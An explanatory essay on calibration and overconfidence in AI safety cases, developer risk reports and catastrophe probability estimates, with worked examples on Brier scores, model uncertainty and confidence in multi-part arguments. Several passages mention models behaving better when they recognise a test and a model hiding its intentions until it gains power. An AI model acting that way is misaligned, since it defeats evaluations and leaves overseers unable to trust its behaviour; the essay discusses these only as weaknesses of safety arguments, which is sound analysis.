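# Calibration and overconfidence in published AI risk estimates and safety cases

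## Safety cases, risk estimates and what calibration means

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents arguing that those systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Researchers and forecasters publish probabilities that AI will cause one. Both groups are judging the likelihood of something nobody has yet observed, and they may be more certain than the evidence allows. Forecasting researchers use the term *calibration* for the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. About 90% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 90% probability turn out to be true. *Overconfidence* means stating more certainty than accuracy or evidence warrants.

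### The documents and the numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition is close to the UK Ministry of Defence's, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) take as their starting point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They date the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Its claim is what the developer wants others to accept. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

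*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case template about cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would not give extra help to attackers using conventional methods in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This is an "inability" argument because it relies on what the model cannot do. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for the claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

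Developers have only begun to write finished safety cases, as opposed to templates, for released models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists them among the processes the company has introduced. Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have kept the substance of those in aviation or nuclear power, which start with a system's design and follow it until it is decommissioned. Most of the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, and they see a danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision already made.

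A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models and safeguards, ending in a rating such as "very low". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires itself to publish such reports under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning roughly that the models are very unlikely to have unnoticed, seriously harmful tendencies across many situations. Four claims support it, two using "unlikely" and two the weaker "somewhat unlikely", and they draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour.

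The step up to "very unlikely" may be sound, because several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. A shared weakness, such as models behaving better when they can tell they are being tested, could weaken more than one of them. Nobody can score a phrase like "very unlikely" until someone attaches a number to it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

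A catastrophic-risk estimate is usually just a stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, as its author defines it, by a given date. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. Someone who counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, or who only considers the period up to 2050, is estimating the probability of a different event.

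A statement about risk can involve two probabilities, one stated in the claim and one expressing confidence that the claim is correct. A low stated probability gives little assurance if confidence in the claim is also low. Barrett and colleagues explain the distinction with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If past forecasts of sun have failed one time in twenty, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in that", where the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. Similarly, a developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, which is hard to support with much confidence, or that the chance of damage above some number of dollars or lives stays below a stated percentage, which may be easier to support.

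### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whatever the outcome. *Resolution* is also a property of a set, and measures how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. When resolution is good, events given high probabilities happen more often than events given low ones.

The Brier score combines both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. As defined in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

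Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. Ana gives 80% to five events and 20% to the rest. Four events in her 80% group happen, and one in her 20% group does. In the 80% group, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the four events that happen and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the one that doesn't, which makes 0.80 in total. The squared errors in the 20% group also total 0.80, so her Brier score is 1.60 ÷ 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 50% to every event, so his squared error is 0.25 each time and his score is 0.25. Carla sorts the events as Ana does but gives them 100% and 0%. Her squared error is 0 for eight events and 1 for each of the other two, so her score is 0.20.

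| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The middle columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

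The derivation groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability *p*. If *q* is the share of events in a group that happen, the group's average squared error is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Miscalibration is the average of the first term across groups, weighted by group size. For Carla's upper group this term is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and it is the same for her lower group. The q(1 − q) terms, averaged the same way, equal uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the overall share of events that happen times the share that do not, here 0.5 × 0.5, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Carla's group frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, are both 0.3 away from 0.5, so her resolution is 0.09. The appendix of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains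 the full derivation.

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since he said 50% and half the events happened. But his forecasts didn't help anyone tell which events to prepare for, and anyone who knew the average rate could have made them. By the benchmark in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecaster must score below the uncertainty term, which means resolution must exceed miscalibration. Carla meets that benchmark and Ben does not. An overconfident forecaster who has some idea which events will happen can be more useful than a calibrated one who has none, though Carla would do better still if she changed her probabilities to match Ana's.

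Forecasts can be well calibrated and still contain little information. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) applied a general version of the Murphy decomposition to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration in its average forecasts of inflation and growth. The forecasts were nevertheless far worse for the next quarter than for the current one, which Pohle attributed to lost resolution. In the Bank of England's forecasts, resolution mostly declined gradually towards zero at longer horizons, and miscalibration often rose after that. Economists have decades of outcomes to learn from, yet their forecasts become uninformative quite soon. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 looks much further ahead and is based on much less evidence.

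Ten forecasts are far too few to establish calibration. If Ana's 80% were exactly right, all five events in that group would still happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and she would look underconfident. Calibration is even harder to establish for rare events. If something happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says "impossible" gets 0.0100. The scores are nearly identical, but for catastrophes the difference between a small risk and none is most of what people want to know.

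### Faults that go by the same name

Critics use "overconfident" for at least three faults, and the evidence that exposes one may be useless against another.

Carla's probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and a long enough record of resolved forecasts will show this.

A number can also be more precise than its evidence supports. An estimate of 3.7% is too precise if the evidence cannot distinguish 1% from 10%, and a mid-range estimate such as 52.4% can have the same problem. Scoring will not reveal this, because a forecaster who says 3.7% and one who says 4% will have nearly identical scores. Readers can check for it by asking what evidence would have led the author to a different number, and whether anyone could have obtained that evidence.

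Finally, an argument can be too weak for its conclusion even when the conclusion is true. If an inspector glances at a bridge from a passing car and calls it sound, the inspection is inadequate even if the bridge stays up. Checking the outcome won't reveal this weakness, because the outcome agrees with the claim, so someone has to read the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion while disputing part of the assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Comparing only the two organisations' final ratings would miss this difference.

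A *sharpened* probability is stated more precisely, or closer to 0 or 1, than the evidence behind it supports. The term covers extreme numbers and false precision, but not weak arguments for true conclusions. It is different from *sharpness*, a desirable property in forecasting, which is the degree to which a forecast concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007 that forecasts should be "as sharp as possible subject to calibration", and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) adopts this principle. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists "refinement" and "resolution" as other names for sharpness. In the example, Ana is sharper than Ben, and her forecasts are better as a result. Carla is sharper than Ana but has no more information, so her probabilities are sharpened. Pohle adds that forecasters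 may often face a trade-off in which seeking more resolution also increases miscalibration.

An estimate can express too much certainty that AI is safe or too much certainty that it will cause disaster. If the evidence supports only a range of 2% to 40%, a developer who puts the risk at 0.01% and an essayist who puts it at 99% are both far too confident. Overconfidence is different from excessive pessimism or optimism. Someone who says 10% when the evidence points to 1% overstates the risk but expresses less certainty than the evidence supports, while someone who declares disaster inevitable overstates both the risk and their certainty.

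### An event that happens at most once

Forecasters can calibrate their predictions of unique events if there are enough comparable events. Every election is unique, but a forecaster who gives a 70% chance to one candidate in each of a hundred elections still builds up a record. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to calibrate because there is no set of comparable catastrophes with probabilities assigned beforehand, most of the deadlines are decades away, and the worst outcome would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

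A single outcome would do little to settle which risk estimate was better. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe occurs. Their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold difference, but the outcome would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because the two people had given it probabilities of 99% and 90%. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by a factor of ten, but that evidence would arrive too late to be useful. Years without a catastrophe add to the evidence, but even a long run of them supports only a limited claim about future risk.

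*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, describes the same problem for forecasts of when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work. No such forecast has resolved, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. How far skill carries over is still an open question. The study concerns timing rather than catastrophe, but resolved forecasts are lacking for both. Language models drafted most of the study's text, with staff directing and checking it.

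The remaining tests are indirect, and each can catch some errors, but none supplies the missing frequency. Researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve within a few years, including milestones on the way to dangerous capabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate short-range forecasts), included such questions. Researchers can also check whether a person's probabilities are consistent, for example that catastrophe by 2050 is never rated likelier than catastrophe by 2100, and whether answers change when only the wording changes. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift expert dates for advanced AI by ten to fifteen years. Experiments can show how people and language models generally turn evidence into probabilities. In older industries, published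 risk numbers can be compared with decades of operation. Outside reviewers of safety cases and risk reports can vary an argument's assumptions to see how far the conclusion moves, and search for *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they held. After an incident, anyone can compare what a developer had called unlikely with what its models did.

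## How much confidence an argument for low risk can support

The chance that an argument for low risk contains a mistake limits how low a risk the argument can establish. Part of that limit follows from elementary probability and applies to any subject. The rest depends on the argument's structure and on how much experience people have with the system.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader deciding what to do also needs to consider what happens if it isn't. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

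P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The last factor, P(not A), is the *model uncertainty*: the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is itself wrong.

Say an argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. A reader thinks the argument is 95% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 1% if it were not. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595,

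or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the argument's own figure, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A more refined analysis that lowered the stated risk to 1 in 100,000, but was no more likely to be sound, would only bring the total down to about 5 in 10,000. Raising the chance of soundness to 99% would bring it down to 2 in 10,000. Once a stated risk is this low, checking the argument does more good than lowering the number.

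The effect grows as the stated risk shrinks. In the one-in-a-billion example, Ord and his co-authors suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

There is some evidence on how often expert arguments contain flaws, though none of it comes from safety cases. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though these were mostly rounding and transcription mistakes.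 These figures don't measure the reliability of any particular safety argument, but they make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw is one in a million.

An argument for low risk can be flawed in its calculation, its model or its theory, and repeating the calculation would catch only the first kind of flaw. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In an AI safety case, the equivalents might be a script that miscounts test results, an assumption that real attackers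 behave like the testers, and a mistaken understanding of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. A failed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Ord and his co-authors discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which set an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the risk from one route to disaster. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Their repaired argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so as far as anyone can tell, the original conclusion was right despite the flaw.

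A reasonable value for P(X | not A) is the risk the reader would have assigned without the argument. This also answers the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. With AI, people disagree about this starting risk. If the developer's argument above puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and is 95% likely to be sound, a reader who would otherwise have said one in a million ends up at about 1 in 10,000, while one who would have said 10% ends up at about 1 in 200. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, even though both give the argument the same chance of being sound.

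The correction also lowers very high estimates, since an extreme estimate in either direction requires an argument that is almost certainly sound. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of disaster. A reader who thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and who would put the chance at 10% if it were not, should estimate about 81%.

### Assuming the worst about the remaining doubt

Safety engineers sometimes avoid estimating P(X | not A) by assuming the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from what they call "the inevitability of uncertainty" about such claims. Their conservative bound applies to an engineer who is 1 − *x* confident that a system's probability of failure is at most *y*. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and failure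 is certain if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If an engineer is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, *x*, so claiming that the system can never fail would barely lower the bound. To lower it to 1 in 1,000 with the original claim, the engineer would need to be about 99.91% confident in that claim.

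This is often too harsh. The claim "at most 1 in 10,000" is false if the true figure is 2 in 10,000, but the worst case treats that near miss as certain failure. An engineer who can make a second, weaker claim gets a much better bound. Suppose she is 95% confident that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and 99.9% confident that it is at most 1 in 100. Only 0.1% of her belief now has to go to certain failure, and another 4.9% goes to 1 in 100. The worst case is

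0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.049 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0016,

or 0.16% instead of 5%. Developers could use this by publishing their confidence in several thresholds instead of one.

The bound is also too pessimistic when the system has already run without failing, since a system that was certain to fail would have failed the first time. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how to combine confidence that software has no faults with a record of failure-free operation, and still get a prediction that is guaranteed to be conservative. Suppose someone is 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it has then run 1,000 times without failing. In the worst case, the program has a fault that makes it fail roughly once in 1,000 runs, which is rare enough to have plausibly escaped notice. By Bayes' rule, the clean record reduces the 5% doubt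 to about 1.9%, so the chance of failure on the next run is at most 1.9% of 1 in 1,000, or about 2 in 100,000.

That improvement depends on the future resembling the past. A thousand uneventful runs on office work are weak evidence of how a model will behave in its first week controlling a data centre. The harsh bound is harder to dismiss for a new model in a new setting, though it still assumes that every error in the safety argument leads to disaster.

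### Doubt in an argument with many parts

Most safety cases contain many claims, each with its own doubts. Barrett and colleagues examined how these accumulate in a fragment of the cyberattack template. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
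- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three claims has evidence behind it and a side condition that must hold for the evidence to count. The three claims together must also be enough to support the conclusion. This makes seven components, and the argument needs all of them.

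There are two simple ways to calculate confidence in the main claim. The product method multiplies the seven confidences together. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtracts the total from one. If each component has the same confidence *p*, reaching 95% overall requires:

- **Product:** *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927
- **Sum of doubts:** 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

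Whether one multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about how organisations and attackers will behave. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three claims, and some doubt about the side conditions, multiplying gave about 20% confidence in the fragment, and adding the doubts gave none. A full safety case is much larger, and with 50 components, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.9% in each.

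The product method assumes that the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. That is doubtful here, because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Adding up the doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and his co-authors say it does. However the components are related, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Subtracting that sum from one therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that all the components are true.

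An argument that needs every component to hold can be stronger than it looks if the components tend to fail together. With seven components and 95% confidence in each, overall confidence is at least 65%, and it is 70% if the components fail independently. If all seven could only fail together, for example because one incompetent team was responsible for everything, overall confidence would be 95%. A shared weakness concentrates the failures in the same cases, which leaves more cases in which everything works.

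Both methods also penalise thoroughness. When a developer makes a hidden assumption explicit, the calculated confidence falls because the argument has another component, even though the argument has improved. The same problem affects arguments for danger that multiply the probabilities of their premises, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. In both cases, a low product may partly reflect how finely the author divided the argument.

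Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, although they had proposed both. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion. They illustrate the choice with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
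|---|---|---|
| All must hold, however their doubts are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| All must hold in sequence, with 89% and 95% confidence in the later steps if the earlier ones succeed | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 85% |
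| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | the highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

Roughly the same confidence in the parts of an argument can therefore support anywhere from 55% to 99.7% confidence in its conclusion, depending on how the parts are related. Anyone who publishes an overall figure without explaining that relationship leaves out the most important assumption.

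The new approach leaves the result for the shutdown fragment at about 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby read the fragment's three claims as a sequence in which each step presupposes the one before. Multiplying the confidence figures is then exactly right without assuming independence, provided each figure is the confidence in that step if the earlier ones succeed.

### Two arguments for the same conclusion

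The most promising way to gain confidence, shown in the last row of the table, is to combine two arguments that each support the whole conclusion and fail for unrelated reasons. The remaining doubt is then the product of their separate doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports it with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. Together they leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence. Getting from 95% to 99.5% by testing alone would mean removing nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

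When either of two arguments would be enough to show that risk is low, a shared weakness reduces their combined support, unlike in an argument that needs every part. If there is a 2% chance of a problem that would defeat both, adding more arguments with the same weakness cannot bring the combined doubt below 2%. A model's ability to recognise tests, known as *evaluation awareness*, could defeat ten sets of behavioural tests as easily as one. A limit on what the model can access would not fail for that reason, so it may add more confidence than an eleventh set of tests.

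Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about independence by multiplying their combined confidence by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If they are only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse, their overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in independence is low. But multiplying treats a failure of independence as if it removed all support for the claim. By their own reasoning about overlapping arguments, the combination should never be weaker than its stronger member. Giving 90% weight to the independent case and 10% to complete overlap yields 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

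A safety case can combine several arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis of this kind, in which physicists examined whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole. They first argued that any such black hole would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought this structure made the case significantly stronger, but still wanted further work on the chance that the whole analysis was flawed.

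### What a record without failures can show

Direct experience avoids some of these problems, because a long run without failures needs no elaborate argument. How much it can show depends on its length. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level:

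(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. A developer who wants to show by testing alone that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks needs about 30,000 tasks without misbehaviour. The true probability could be far lower than the upper bound, but a developer who states a much lower one needs a reason beyond the test results.

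Engineers in other fields reached this limit long ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that can be allowed to fail only extremely rarely, such as once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, testing would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They concluded that nobody can establish reliability of this order by testing before a system enters service. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, and AI developers can run millions of trials, but the trials have to resemble real use, the testers have to notice failures, and the model has to stay the same. If the developer retrains it, the count starts again unless there is good reason to think the old results carry over.

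For catastrophes that affect the whole world, there is only one record, and it grows by one year at a time. Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% and another thinks it is 0.1%. A single year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.009. To favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, the number of safe years *n* must satisfy

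(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ = 20, so *n* = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 331.

That is about 330 years. After ten safe years, someone who began undecided between the two estimates would have moved from 50% to 52% confidence in the lower one. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% at the same odds would take about 3,300 years.

Years without a disaster quickly become strong evidence against very high risk estimates. Thirty-one such years favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 10% by about 20 to 1, and ten favour 1% over 50% by more than 900 to 1. A prediction of near-certain disaster within a few years will be clearly wrong if none happens, but someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% a year when it is really 1% would probably never discover the error from the record alone.

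Even this arithmetic gives too favorable a result, because it assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. AI systems change every few months, and safe years with weaker systems provide less evidence about stronger ones. Extinction risk is also harder to judge from the past, because people can only look back on a history they survived and would see a clean record even if they had just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the collider argument.

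Smaller accidents may provide an earlier test. Ord and colleagues note that when a risk estimate also predicts lesser, more common disasters, researchers can compare those predictions with what happens. This works if large and small accidents have similar causes. But a model that occasionally deletes the wrong files may have little in common with one that deliberately hides its intentions until it has more power. If so, researchers would learn little about the second kind of failure by counting incidents of the first.

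### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

All of these calculations need somebody to supply probabilities, and some safety researchers doubt that the results mean anything. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016, published as a journal article in 2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. For each one, they tried to reproduce the original example and then change it until the result became implausible. They succeeded with nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't lend itself to variation.

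In one case, they extended an argument from two hazards to twenty-one. With good evidence for every hazard, the claim that the system was safe had a calculated support of 0.80. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested a problem. The support fell only to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. Next, they combined nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The support fell to 0.08, so an arbitrary decision about how to divide up the hazards changed the result far more than the evidence of danger did.

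Another technique calculated confidence that a system was safe partly from confidence that its engineers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone who had almost no confidence in the list would not be 86% sure that the system was safe. A third technique used a questionnaire that asked whether the reviewers were independent, whether they had attended workshops and whether information about their competence was available, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could score very highly.

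These counterexamples show that the techniques can go badly wrong, but not how often they do in practice. Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof lies with the people who propose the techniques, and they found little evidence that the techniques work. Most proposals offered a single worked example. One included an experiment with 31 master's students, who were somewhat inconsistent when they judged the same argument more than once. Another reported a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway also worry that people may trust a precise number more than a verbal judgment based on the same evidence.

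Bloomfield and Rushby reply in defence of Assurance 2.0, the approach to safety cases set out in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a check for logical soundness and a search for defeaters. An argument with strong evidence against one of its claims would fail this first stage, so good evidence elsewhere could not hide the problem. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the completeness of the hazard list, so if that confidence falls almost to zero, confidence in safety does too. They think the example in which hazards are divided arbitrarily is contrived. If someone splits one test campaign into ten, they say, each part should receive less confidence than the whole, and the total should not change much.

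This answers the counterexamples fairly well, but it moves much of the difficulty to the first stage, where assessors decide whether each claim is true enough to keep. Bloomfield and Rushby give no general threshold for that decision. When they reworked the shutdown fragment, they kept claims held at 48% and 56% confidence, which one might expect the soundness check to reject. Those figures were only illustrative, but a real assessor would face the same choice. The reply about splitting a test campaign also relies on assessors to adjust their numbers sensibly, and whether they do is an empirical question.

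There is still a case for using numbers, because words can be misread. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. Calculating confidence also shows which claim adds the most doubt and how much the conclusion changes when someone questions an assumption. These uses only require the numbers to be roughly right relative to one another, but deciding whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe requires them to be right in absolute terms. The two sides are closer on this point than their dispute suggests. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had already advised treating absolute figures with caution and using them mainly for less critical systems.

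Graydon and Holloway suggest tests that could settle more of the dispute. Different people applying a technique for calculating confidence to the same argument should get similar results, and acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar scores. Researchers could run both tests on AI safety cases now. Checking whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents would require a large collection of AI safety cases with known outcomes, which does not yet exist.

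## Experiments on how people and language models state probabilities

Psychologists have tested for half a century how well people estimate the probabilities that such calculations need. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1982 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, describes the standard experiment. Participants answer many questions that each have two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. For each question, they choose an answer and give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they are right. The researchers then group the answers by stated probability and count how many in each group were correct.

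Participants are usually overconfident, but the size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, published in 1977, people judged whether the child who made each drawing came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 68%. On easy questions, people are right more often than they expect. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*.

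According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), the simplest explanation for overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when the questions get harder. Suppose a group's confidence matches its accuracy when it answers 75% of questions correctly, but changes only half as much as its accuracy does. On a hard test with 55% accuracy, the group reports 65% confidence and looks overconfident by ten points. On an easy test with 95% accuracy, it reports 85% and looks underconfident by ten. This pattern can arise even if nobody is vain or has a stake in the answer. A headline figure for overconfidence therefore depends on the questions as well as the people, and will not transfer to a different set of questions.

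### Percentages, odds and words

The form of a question can matter far more than any of this when the event is rare. In a survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. A follow-up survey of people from the same sample asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. It first gave them ten examples for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers were:

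| Event before 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 in the second format, where the typical respondent rated extinction from AI as a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. Neither median is better evidence of what the public believes. Most respondents probably had no settled belief about probabilities this small and used the question to judge what answer would be reasonable.

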